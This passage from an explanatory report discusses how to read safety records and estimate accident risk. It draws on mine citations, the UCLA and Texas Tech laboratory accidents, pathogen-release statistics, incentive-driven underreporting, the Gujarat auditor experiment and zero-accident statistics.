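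Concealment doesn't explain everything, because even the official book listed hazards that nobody corrected, such as conveyor belts that needed cleaning. In the 18 months before the explosion, inspectors also failed to examine parts of the mine and missed coal dust and flaws in the ventilation plan, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB*. The review itself (MSHA, 2012) describes the inspectors as dedicated but sometimes limited by inexperience and poor supervision. The reviewers came from outside the district but worked for MSHA, so they had some reason to be gentle.

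### Hospitals under inspection

Hospitals also seem to perform differently when inspectors are present. A private accrediting body, usually the Joint Commission, inspects most US hospitals in unannounced visits. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during these visits with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, at 1,984 hospitals. Within 30 days, 7.03% of patients admitted during a visit had died, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death per 800 patients. It was larger at major teaching hospitals.

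The effect is small, and the researchers could not see what staff did differently. But the timing is hard to explain unless staff behaved differently while inspectors were there. An inspection report may therefore describe a site at its best even when nobody hid anything.

Passing the inspection is not very informative either. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that state agencies inspected instead. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals, but the difference did not meet the threshold the researchers had set for significance. After surgery, the rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals had slightly fewer readmissions for medical conditions, and their patients rated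 them slightly lower.

The study shows that choosing an accredited hospital over a state-inspected one makes little difference to a patient's chance of survival. It can't show whether inspection works, because both groups of hospitals were inspected. The detailed findings of each visit might be more informative than the certificate, but the study did not test them.

### How to read a violation record

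The first step is to divide violations by inspection hours and compare the rate with that of similar sites. One year of records is too little to judge a small site. The average metal or nonmetal mine gets about 20 hours of inspection and one "significant and substantial" citation a year. A second citation would double its rate from 5 to 10 per 100 hours, which could easily happen by chance. Pooling several years makes the rate steadier but may hide a recent change.

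A reader also needs to sort violations by the kind of accident they could cause. The law firm Crowell & Moring complains in *MSHA's Dilemma* that inspectors cite missing labels and small oil leaks as hazards. The firm is advising mine operators to contest such citations, so it has an interest, but about four-fifths of citations do lack the S&S mark. The mark alone is a poor guide to disaster risk, because an unguarded gear that could crush one worker's hand might qualify for it. MSHA has offered calculators for narrower groups of rules, including the 49 most often linked to fatal accidents and 9 key ones for underground coal mines. A reader worried about an explosion would count violations involving ventilation, gas and coal dust, including missed examinations for gas and dust.

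Repeat violations, like repeat audit findings, matter most when they concern the same part of the site. Citation closing dates can help identify slow repairs. Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, reports that government auditors examined 706,007 mine citations and similar notices from 2013 to 2019, and that MSHA closed 31% of them after the deadline for fixing the problem. Some mines may have made the repair on time and then waited for the inspector to return, so a late closure is a reason to ask for the repair record. It is best to include contested citations and label them as contested, because waiting for a final ruling, as MSHA's pattern rules required, removes many of the most recent violations.

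Differences between inspectors can look like differences between sites. Suppose one local office averages 12 citations per 100 hours and another averages 24. A mine with a rate of 22 under the first office has nearly twice the local average, while a mine with 26 under the second is close to average. If a site's count suddenly changes, the reader should check whether a new inspector has taken over. Yorio, Willmer and Haight found that the relation between citations and later injuries did not differ significantly between MSHA districts. This is mildly reassuring, but inspectors within the same district may still vary.

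Finally, the reader should ask whether managers knew the inspector was coming, and compare the official record with documents the site kept for its own use. Maintenance orders, production reports and shift notes are useful because staff need them to run the site. At Upper Big Branch, an inspector who had seen the production and maintenance books would have known about the missing sprays.

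## Judging research laboratories, where accidents are poorly counted

A mine has a permanent identification number, a count of hours worked and a fixed list of events it must report. Most research laboratories have none of these. Universities need not keep the federal injury log, and many of the people working in their laboratories are students rather than employees. Nobody routinely counts the hours they work or the experiments they run. Even if one in 100 of these workers had a recordable injury each year, a university group of eight would have one about every 12 years.

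Laboratory work also keeps changing. According to the Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, laboratory workers typically handle more kinds of hazardous chemicals than factory workers do, in smaller amounts, and their procedures can change often. A chemistry group's old incidents may therefore involve reactions it no longer runs and students who have since graduated, whereas a refinery's leaks come from much the same pipes each year.

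When the Board wrote its report on Texas Tech, no national system recorded incidents in academic laboratories. The Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 university incidents since 2001. This count doesn't give an incident rate, because nobody knows how many incidents the Board missed or how much work the laboratories did.

### The fire at UCLA

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, was drawing up tert-butyllithium, a chemical that ignites in air. The plunger came out of her syringe and the liquid caught fire. She also knocked over an open flask of solvent, and her clothes caught fire. She was not wearing a lab coat. She died of her burns 18 days later.

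The university's own inspectors had visited the laboratory on 30 October and found more than a dozen deficiencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Felony charges filed against UC and a UCLA chemistry professor*. Researchers were not wearing lab coats, and the laboratory kept more than 10 gallons of flammable solvent outside the proper cabinets. Kemsley (2009), in *Learning From UCLA*, used university and state records to reconstruct what happened next. The laboratory fixed some faults on the spot. On 5 November the chemical safety officer asked the professor, Patrick Harran, for a meeting about the rest. Harran asked to wait until the group left its overcrowded temporary rooms, and the officer agreed. UCLA's rules generally allowed 30 days for corrections, so the deadline passed about a month before the fire, and the group did not move until early January.

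California's workplace safety regulator later cited UCLA for violations that included failing to correct problems the inspectors had found. The university had fixed nearly a dozen of these problems by June 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UCLA lab fire probe criticized*.

The inspection identified one likely reason the burns were so severe, but not what started the fire. An inspector checking coats and cabinets would not see how someone fills a syringe. Sangji was using a 60 ml plastic syringe to move roughly 50 ml at a time through a 1.5-inch needle. The chemical's supplier recommended a syringe that holds twice the amount being transferred and a needle one to two feet long. For amounts over 50 ml, it advised a method that needs no syringe.

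Even the missing coat is inconclusive evidence. A colleague tried to smother the flames with a lab coat but had to drop it when it caught fire too. UCLA has since bought flame-resistant coats. Missing coats may also have been common in laboratories that never had a serious fire, so the finding alone would not have distinguished this laboratory from others. The missed deadline is better evidence of poor control, though nobody has published how many other UCLA laboratories had missed theirs.

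A similar accident had happened 13 months earlier. Ethanol splashed onto a graduate student who was working as a paid researcher, and a Bunsen burner ignited it. The student was not wearing a protective coat and spent a week in hospital. UCLA did not tell the state regulator, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Serious lab accident at UCLA in 2007 was not reported*. An investigator for the regulator found the case in September 2009 while examining the university's records.

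UCLA vice-chancellor Kevin Reed told the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2010), that the two accidents should not be linked, because the university had issued coats to both researchers and neither was wearing one. The fires involved different chemicals, but the first accident was a reason to check whether people wore their coats, and the October inspectors found that they did not.

### The near miss at Texas Tech

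On 7 January 2010, a chemical detonated in a Texas Tech University laboratory. A graduate student lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. He and a junior colleague had been making an explosive compound in batches of up to 300 milligrams. They wanted enough for all their tests, so they made about 10 grams at once. The professors in charge had told some students of a 100-milligram limit, but none of the students the U.S. Chemical Safety Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. No rule required the pair to ask before making more.

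About three years earlier, a student in the same research groups had mixed up units and made 30 grams of an explosive. A professor happened to ask about the amount at a group meeting and immediately split the material into smaller portions. Nobody told anyone outside the groups. This was a precursor, since the student had already made a dangerous quantity and only luck had kept it from going off.

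In the other earlier incident, a reaction began to give off gas with loud bangs, and the frightened student ran away. The laboratory concluded that students should stay to brief the emergency responders. The Board thought the laboratory had missed the more useful lessons, because nobody had assessed the danger beforehand and no policy prompted students to consult a professor.

The Board argued that written procedures based on the 30-gram near miss might have made the explosion less likely. That is plausible, but the student who was later injured had watched the professor deal with the 30 grams and still made a large batch. A database entry would probably have achieved little unless it had led to a firm limit or a rule about asking permission.

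Texas Tech also had inspectors, who frequently found general safety violations in the 118 chemistry laboratories and reported them to the professor and the head of department, but often nobody fixed them. The safety office could not close a laboratory, and it reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over the professors. The university's chemical safety plan dealt mostly with toxic exposure, so a laboratory could have followed it closely and still had no effective control over explosives.

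After the explosion, the professors set a limit of 50 milligrams, and the university moved the safety office under the vice president for research, who controls internal research money. Changes like these are far more specific than a promise to improve safety culture, and an outsider can check whether they are still in force.

### What a "release" report means

Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have stricter reporting duties. The US government keeps a list of "select agents", germs and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or crops, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Laboratories must register with the Federal Select Agent Program to keep or work with these agents. Any laboratory, registered or not, must immediately report a theft, loss or release of one.

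A loss means a laboratory can't account for material. In 2024 laboratories reported nine losses and no thefts. They later recovered the material in one case, and the other eight resulted from record-keeping errors, such as failing to update the inventory after using up a sample.

A release is any event that exposes a worker to the agent or lets it past the primary barriers meant to contain it. Needlesticks and spills outside a safety cabinet both count. None of the 273 releases reported in 2024 spread outside a laboratory or made anyone ill, although readers may take the word to mean an escape into the community.

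| 2024 | Registered laboratories | Unregistered laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Release reports | 83 | 190 |
| Minimal or no risk of exposure | 42 | 0 |
| Involved exposure | 41 | 190 |
| People given health checks or treatment | 69 | 876 |

(The program gives the 42 low-risk releases only as a national total, but the other figures imply that all of them came from registered laboratories.)

Unregistered laboratories accounted for 93% of the people who received health checks or treatment. Many are hospital or diagnostic laboratories, where a technician may open a patient's sample on an ordinary bench and learn only later that it contained a dangerous microbe such as *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a long feverish illness. The number of reports they file therefore depends partly on how many infected patients they test. Registered laboratories know what they are handling, so their 83 reports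 are more relevant to judging how well they control it.

The same pattern appeared in 2018. *Records reveal safety lapses violations at US labs*, published by the campaign group Judicial Watch, includes figures showing 193 releases that year. In 138 of them, staff had handled the agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment. Reports from registered laboratories rose from 66 in 2018 to 83 in 2024, although the number of registered laboratories had mostly been falling. The rise could mean more accidents, more work or more willingness to report. The annual figures include the number of people approved to handle select agents (8,902 at the end of 2024) but not how many hours they spent doing so.

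The program states that since 2003, work with select agents in regulated laboratories has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness or death among the general public. This statement leaves out laboratory workers who fell ill and recovered.

National totals are also little help in judging a particular laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and suspended no registrations. Its summary of inspections in 2025 (Federal Select Agent Program, 2026) is about how quickly it issued its reports, which is useful to the laboratories but doesn't show what the inspectors found.

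### Incidents that outsiders brought to light

In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University fell ill with a *Brucella* infection after cleaning a chamber used to expose animals to the bacteria. Blood tests suggested that three other workers had been exposed to the germ that causes Q fever. The law required the university to report these events, but it did not. They became public in 2007, after the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, requested the university's records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which helps run the select agent program, suspended the university's work with select agents, and the university later paid a $1 million penalty.

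Houston Landing's *Galveston biolabs disclose mishaps that potentially exposed workers to infectious diseases* reports that most laboratories' incidents become public only when journalists or others request records. The Galveston laboratories are unusual in releasing theirs without a request. A laboratory with a public list of mishaps can therefore look worse than one that hasn't received a request.

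In June 2014, a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a method that might not have killed them all, then passed the samples to colleagues who worked with less protection. Staff noticed only because bacteria grew on a plate they had kept longer than planned. Dozens of employees may have been exposed, though none fell ill. In an internal review, the agency blamed the lack of an approved written plan and a proven method for killing the bacteria.

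Soon afterwards, it also emerged that a CDC influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a much deadlier strain and sent it to the Department of Agriculture. Scientists there noticed the contamination in May, but the CDC's leaders did not learn of it until about six weeks later.

Muoio (2016), in *Labs handling hazardous agents report no accidental transmissions in 2015*, recounts that Tom Frieden, then the CDC's director, appointed internal and external advisory groups on laboratory safety and called the lapses a symptom of a broader problem. The external group found that leaders' commitment to safety had been inconsistent and that training was inadequate. The internal review was more useful for understanding how live anthrax left the laboratory, while the external review was more useful for judging whether something similar could happen elsewhere in the agency.

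### How good are the data?

Canada has one of the few national systems devoted to laboratory exposures. Its licensed laboratories must report exposures to all but the least dangerous human pathogens. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures affecting 132 people, with one confirmed and two suspected infections. The rate was 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences, compared with an average of 55.5 from 2016 to 2023, a difference that chance could explain.

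A licence is a poor denominator because it may cover three people or three hundred. Academic laboratories had 109 exposures per 1,000 licences and private companies had 11. Companies may be more careful, do less of the risky work or report less. Each company exposure affected four people on average, which might mean that companies mostly report the larger ones. Tran and colleagues had no data on the size of each workforce and write that they cannot estimate how much goes unreported. The 2024 count may still grow, because they extracted it ten days after the year ended and some reports arrive late. One exposure from 2018 took 2,062 days to reach the system.

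Reviews of published cases are an even weaker guide to how often accidents happen. *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. About half of the infections involved a single type of *Salmonella*. The researchers warn that relying on public reports biases their results, and they call for a formal global reporting system. The true number of infections is at least 309, and a country with many published infections may just have laboratories that publish more.

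Ménard and Trant (2020) concluded in *A review and critique of academic lab safety research* that research on safety in academic chemistry laboratories was underdeveloped, and that nobody had gathered the data needed to tell whether safety attitudes and behaviour were changing.

Yorio and Moore's study linked mines' records to later serious accidents, but there seems to be no strong study that does the same for laboratories. The UCLA and Texas Tech cases don't establish such a link, because investigators examined those laboratories only after accidents. So nobody can defensibly estimate how much an overdue correction or a missing incident report raises a laboratory's risk.

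### What an outsider can still judge

The easiest check is whether the laboratory corrected the hazards it already knew about. A visitor can list the findings and deadlines from the last inspection report, then look for each hazard in the laboratory. At UCLA in December 2008, a visitor could have done this in an afternoon and would have found people without lab coats. An extension is acceptable if the laboratory stops the dangerous work in the meantime, but Harran's group at UCLA got a postponement and continued the work.

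Outside records, such as campus clinic visits, fire brigade callouts and workers' compensation claims, can also reveal events that the laboratory never reported. One unreported hospital stay or infection is enough to show that a log with few entries is no reassurance. Finding no unreported events is only mildly reassuring, and only if someone has looked for them.

Openness about incidents deserves some credit, but the entries still need to be read. Boston University's *Potential Exposure Incident Summary Report Q2 2025* (2025) includes a mouse bite, a razor cut and a jab from a clean needle, all within eight days in April and none involving a hazardous agent. Records of such small events suggest that people in the laboratory do report incidents. The listed responses are less impressive, since two of them amount to more practice. If the same injury recurs after more practice, a safer tool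 would probably help more.

Finally, a visitor can ask who must approve a larger or unfamiliar experiment. Sangji was running a reaction at three times her earlier scale, and the Texas Tech students had increased theirs more than thirtyfold. Chemists often scale up reactions without harm, so a larger batch alone is not a warning sign. But if a student can make that decision alone, the laboratory's past incidents are a poor guide to the risks of experiments that might be run there next week.

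## Checking whether rewards and penalties changed what was recorded

When bonuses, contracts, fines or reputations depend on a safety number, people have a reason to improve it. For example, a refinery manager with a low injury rate may earn a bonus, and a mining company with many violations may lose investors. People can improve the number by working more safely, reclassifying events or not reporting them, and it may look the same in each case.

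Reclassifying an injury can be legal. The US federal injury log includes a cut that a doctor closes with stitches, but not one closed with adhesive strips. A manager who persuades the clinic to use strips lowers the recorded injury rate without preventing any cuts.

Suppose a company ties its managers' bonuses to recordable injuries, and the yearly count drops from 400 to 300. Fewer injuries may have happened, or the company may have recorded fewer of them. Other records might look different in each case.

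| | Recordable injuries | First-aid cases | Fractures and amputations | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 400 | 600 | 40 | 380 |
| After, if work became safer | 300 | 450 | 30 | 285 |
| After, if managers reclassified 100 injuries as first aid | 300 | 700 | 40 | 380 |
| After, if workers stopped reporting 100 injuries | 300 | 600 | 40 | 280 to 380 |

Outsiders usually see only the first column. The other columns help to separate the explanations, but a drop from 40 fractures to 30 could easily be chance. Workers who hide an injury from their employer may also not claim on the employer's insurance. At most companies, each explanation is probably partly true.

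### Injuries that are easy to hide

Workers can leave injuries unreported because they fear a manager, just as they can to earn a bonus. Nonunion miners may have more reason than union miners to fear reprisals, so they may not report injuries that nobody else would notice. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, looked for signs of this underreporting in data on 2,635 underground US coal mines from 1993 to 2010.

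Morantz ranked injuries by how easy they are to hide. Deaths are almost impossible to hide. "Traumatic" injuries, such as amputations, fractures and burns, are visible and have an obvious cause. Nontraumatic injuries, such as back damage from repeated strain, are the easiest to leave out, because a doctor often has to rely on the miner's account. Morantz then compared union and nonunion mines, adjusting for hours worked, size, past injuries and other characteristics.

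| Type of injury | Rate at union mines, as a multiple of the nonunion rate |
|---|---|
| Nontraumatic | 1.35 |
| All injuries | 1.15 |
| Traumatic (including deaths) | 0.77 |
| Deaths | 0.35 |

Union mines look safer when the comparison uses injuries that are harder to hide. Judged only by total recorded injuries, they would seem 15% more dangerous than non-union mines, although their miners died about a third as often.

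The table also allows a rough estimate of how much nonunion mines left out. If union mines were safer by the same proportion for every kind of injury, they should have had 0.77 times as many nontraumatic injuries as nonunion mines, but they recorded 1.35 times as many. The share of these injuries that nonunion mines recorded would then have been about 57% of the share that union mines recorded.

That estimate could be too low. The typical union miner was older (51 in 2010, compared with about 45 for nonunion miners), and older miners may really have more strained backs. Some unions may also encourage exaggerated claims, which would make the union log too long and the nonunion log closer to the truth. In two studies Morantz cites, union and nonunion workers said they had been injured about equally often, but union members were more likely to receive compensation. This supports a difference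 in reporting but doesn't show which group reports correctly.

The estimated effect on deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83% fewer at union mines, and Morantz could not adjust for every difference between union and nonunion mines. From 2005 to 2010, the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant. The gap in nontraumatic injuries had also narrowed since the 1990s, so reporting habits may have become more alike.

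Some researchers seem to have reached the wrong conclusion by counting injuries that are easy to hide. Several studies of the 1970s found more injuries at union mines than at nonunion mines. In 1982 the National Research Council found that this difference disappeared when it counted only the kinds of injury that mines report consistently.

### Falls missing from public ratings

Medicare's Care Compare website shows families how often residents of each nursing home have falls that cause major injury. The homes supply the figures themselves, and HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) warns that fear of a lower score may discourage them from reporting falls.

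Hospitals have no such reason to leave a fall out of their Medicare bills, so the inspector general's office could use those bills to find the missing 43%. These were nearly 18,400 of 42,000 falls that put a resident in hospital with a major injury, according to the *Senior Care Policy Brief* (2025) from LTCCC, a group that campaigns for nursing home residents. The missing share ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC.

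The check doesn't show why homes left falls out. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing homes fail to report 43% of most serious falls* notes that for-profit homes and homes in chains left out more falls, which fits a commercial motive. But falls by short-stay residents were also more likely to be missing, and some of those residents may never have come back from hospital for anyone to update their paperwork. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), an earlier check on agencies that treat patients in their own homes, found that 55% of serious falls were missing. Measuring how much of the underreporting the ratings caused would require similar data from before the ratings existed. Whatever the cause, a family that chooses a home for its low fall rate may be choosing one that leaves out many of its falls.

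### The auditors of Gujarat

Auditors have a reason to write favourable reports if the company they audit decides whether to rehire them. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test what happens when that reason is removed. The audits concerned pollution, not accidents, but someone else can measure pollution again to check whether the auditor told the truth.

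Under a 1996 court scheme, Gujarat's more polluting plants had to hire an auditor to measure their smoke and wastewater in three seasons a year and send the results to the regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably making up readings.

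The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so that it could not shop for a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew about the re-checks but not where they would happen.
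4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise re-checks at a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

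Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but re-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had reported most readings as just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

| | Auditors' particle readings at 75–100% of the limit | Re-checks in the same range |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

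Across all pollutants, the new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, though a gap between 39% and 14% remained. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one. Because the same firms reported more truthfully under the new incentives, the improvement can't come from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new system polluted an average of 0.21 standard deviations less (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in wastewater and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average reduction also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11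 when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. They had good reason to think those readings were real, but the evidence that plants became cleaner is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest.

Over the two years, the auditors' reports under the new system showed 0.10 standard deviations more pollution than those under the old one, even though the plants ended up cleaner. A regulator who had only the reports would have concluded that the reform had failed.

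Because the plants received all the parts as a single package, the experiment can't show which part had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, so that part probably had an effect of its own. The parts also depend on each other, since paying auditors from a central fund would achieve little if plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

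The results are a strong reason to ask who selects and pays a safety auditor, but they don't mean that every dependent auditor is lenient. BP's auditors at Texas City worked for BP and still wrote damning reports. Safety is also harder to re-check than smoke emissions, because although a second auditor can test the same relief valve, two honest auditors might disagree about whether a plant's managers take the risk of explosions seriously.

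### Mine violations in financial reports

The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial reform law passed in 2010, requires mine owners registered with the securities regulator, the SEC, to include their mines' safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. These owners are mainly companies listed on the stock market. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements regarding coal or other mine safety* requires them to report citations, several kinds of order, proposed fines and deaths. According to Ogletree's *Final Rule*, some enforcement actions also require a separate filing within four days. The main one is an "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues for an especially serious hazard.

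The Mine Safety and Health Administration already published this information on its website, so researchers can use the rule to study the effect of publicity separately from the effect of new information. In a study published in 2017, Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to follow the rule with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by about 11% at the affected mines relative to the others, injuries fell by 13%, and productivity fell by 0.9%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. The study covered 151 registered owners and measured citations per inspection hour, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

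There are good reasons to think these mines became safer and did not merely improve their records. Inspectors write the citations, so a company can't leave them out. The law requires companies to disclose deaths but not nonfatal injuries, contrary to Chicago Booth's summary, so owners had little new reason to hide those injuries. The drop in productivity also suggests that mines spent time or money on safety, since hiding an injury barely reduces production.

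The evidence isn't conclusive. Mines still reported their own injuries, and a manager under pressure over citations might discourage reports of every kind. The act also became law three months after the explosion at Upper Big Branch, a mine owned by a listed company. Other listed owners may have faced more pressure from investors and inspectors even without the rule.

Publication probably still mattered because investors read financial reports but few read the mine regulator's website. Mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company disclosed an imminent danger order in a financial filing as when the order appeared only on the website. The median share price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse, which for a company worth $1 billion is $14 million, far more than most fines for a single violation. Senior executives also sign these reports, so the rule may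 have made some of them look at their own mines' records for the first time.

Woody objects that the rule stretches the legal idea of what investors need to know, and that it doesn't cover any mine whose owner isn't registered with the SEC. The second objection matters more for safety, because miners at a privately owned mine don't benefit when a listed company worries about its share price.

### Looking for signs of manipulation

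A reader can start by asking what rewards or penalties depended on the reported number, when they were introduced, and whether the person who classified each event stood to gain. If a bonus or contract depended on the number, a few comparisons can show whether there is reason to distrust the record.

The most useful check compares events that are hard to hide with events that are easy to hide. In Morantz's data, union mines reported 391 injuries for every death and nonunion mines reported 175. A single site has too few deaths for this comparison, but it can use fractures, amputations, ambulance calls and fires instead. If sprains and small cuts fall by 40% while fractures stay level, people may have stopped reporting minor injuries. New gloves could produce the same pattern, so it's worth asking what the site changed and whether gloves prevent the kinds of injuries that fell.

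A sudden change when an incentive starts is another warning sign, because staff can stop filing reports in a day, while improvements such as replacing old machines take months. Suppose a site averages 10 injuries a month and records 6 in the first month of a bonus scheme. A site with an unchanged average would record 6 or fewer about one month in eight, so this is weak evidence of a change. If the site records 36 over six months instead of the expected 60, chance is a very poor explanation. Similar sites without the bonus can show whether something else, such as a quiet season, lowered injuries everywhere.

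Values that cluster just below a threshold also deserve a closer look. If a company must publish every leak above 500 kg, and its log has 24 leaks between 400 and 500 kg but only 4 between 500 and 600 kg, someone may be rounding down. Large leaks are less common than small ones, but that alone is unlikely to explain a sixfold drop exactly at the publication threshold. The same check works for fires recorded as lasting just under the reportable half hour, or repairs that staff mark as finished on the day of the deadline.

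Honest readings can cluster just below a limit. Duflo and colleagues considered whether Gujarat's plants were cleaning their smoke just enough to pass, or whether the regulator had set the limit to suit them. The re-checks ruled out both explanations because the true readings did not cluster there. At the company with the leaks, an engineer could make a similar check by re-estimating a few of the amounts from the pressure in the pipe, the size of the hole and how long the leak lasted.

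The remaining comparison is with records kept for other purposes, like Upper Big Branch's internal books or the hospital bills that exposed the missing falls. The best source is one whose author loses something by leaving an event out. A hospital that forgets to bill for a broken hip doesn't get paid, and a mechanic who doesn't order a new valve can't fix the pump. Workers' compensation claims are less dependable than they seem, because employers whose premiums rise with each claim have a reason to discourage them.

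### When a penalty discourages honesty

Raising the penalty for accidents gives managers more reason to prevent them and more reason to hide them. A manager who cares only about money will report an injury if

**cost of reporting < chance that someone discovers a hidden injury × penalty for hiding it**

Suppose reporting an injury costs the manager a $5,000 bonus, and the penalty for hiding one is $20,000. If the chance of discovery is 10%, hiding costs $2,000 on average and the manager hides the injury. If it is 30%, hiding costs $6,000 and the manager reports. If the company then doubles the bonus to $10,000, hiding pays again, although the manager also has twice as much reason to prevent the injury in the first place. The recorded count would probably fall, but nobody could tell from the count alone how much of the fall was real. (Many managers report because it is the right thing to do,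 so real behaviour is better than this.)

More checking avoids much of this problem because it makes hiding less attractive without raising the penalties that follow an honest report. The mining and pollution evidence fits this reasoning. Gmeiner and Gmeiner found that accidents at US mines fell only once more inspections backed up the higher fines. In Gujarat, penalties were already severe: the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment, yet many plants still broke the pollution limits. Pollution fell after the regulator began to receive reports it could believe.

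Penalties make most sense for things that outsiders can observe, such as deaths, large leaks and inspectors' findings, and for concealment. Often only the people involved know about a near miss, so the chance of anyone discovering an unreported one is close to zero, and even a small penalty can stop the reports. Legal protection for people who report can help only if they trust it. Rewards for reporting near misses can add entries to the log without adding warnings of a serious accident. For example, if each team must file five reports a month, staff can meet the target by reporting loose handrails and trailing cables.

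## Turning the records into an estimate of accident risk

An estimate of accident risk should start from the *base rate*, which is how often serious accidents happen at comparable organizations. The organization's own records then raise or lower the estimate. People who start from the records instead tend to give too much weight to alarming wording.

Calculating a base rate requires the number of accidents and the total number of years that sites operated. In the federal data that Elliott and colleagues studied, 53 of 1,086 chemical plants had a major accident over five years, or about 1% of plants a year. The rate depends heavily on the definition of an accident. Only 3 of those plants had a fatal accident, so the yearly rate of fatal accidents is about one-eighteenth as high.

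Size matters just as much. An average US mine has about a 3 in 1,000 chance of a death in a given year. But a coal mine with 200 full-time workers puts in about 400,000 hours a year, and at the 2024 death rate for coal (8.8 per 100 million hours) it should expect 0.035 deaths a year, more than ten times the figure for an average mine. Narrowing the comparison group helps only while the group has enough deaths to estimate a rate. Coal mines of that size in a single county may have had none, which would give an unusable base rate of zero.

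### What a clean record can prove

The strength of a clean record as evidence of safety depends mostly on its length. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) opens with a 2013 Canadian broadcast in which a defender of some gas pipeline joints called their safety "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site.

Take a site with no serious accident in 10 years. If it averages *r* accidents a year, and one accident doesn't make another more likely, the chance of 10 clean years is e^(−10*r*). The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such luck comes from solving:

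**e^(−10*r*) = 0.05, so *r* = 3.0 ÷ 10 = 0.3 accidents a year**

At 95% confidence, a decade without accidents is compatible with any rate up to about 0.3 a year, or roughly one accident every three years. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is about 3 divided by the number of accident-free years. Ruling out a rate above 1% a year would take 300 accident-free years. An average mine would need nearly 1,000 to show that it was no more dangerous than average.

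The limit of 0.3 is not an estimate of the risk. Regulators require the rule in drug safety, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2 ÷ (5 × the number of trials) as a best estimate. If each year counts as a trial, a clean decade gives 0.04 accidents a year. That figure is reasonable when nothing else is known, but a refinery and a bakery with the same clean record would both get it.

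When the records show no accidents, using the base rate can narrow the estimate of risk. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give the example of a new X-ray dye that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the risk, twelve times the old dye's known risk of 0.15%. If doctors start from the old dye's risk, and allow that the new one might be several times worse, the estimate falls to 0.022% after the 167 patients, with a 95% chance that the true risk is below 0.11%.

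The equivalent calculation for a site is short:

**estimated rate = (A + accidents observed) ÷ (B + years observed), where A ÷ B is the base rate**

B is the weight given to the base rate, measured in years of observation. The more risk varies between comparable sites, the smaller B is. With a base rate of 1% and a B of 100, ten years without an accident lower the estimate only to 0.91% (1 ÷ 110). With a B of 10, they halve it to 0.5% (0.1 ÷ 20). Analysts can estimate B from how much accident rates vary between sites, an approach called empirical Bayes. *Estimating rate of occurrence of rare events with empirical Bayes* (2007) applied it to train derailments in the UK.

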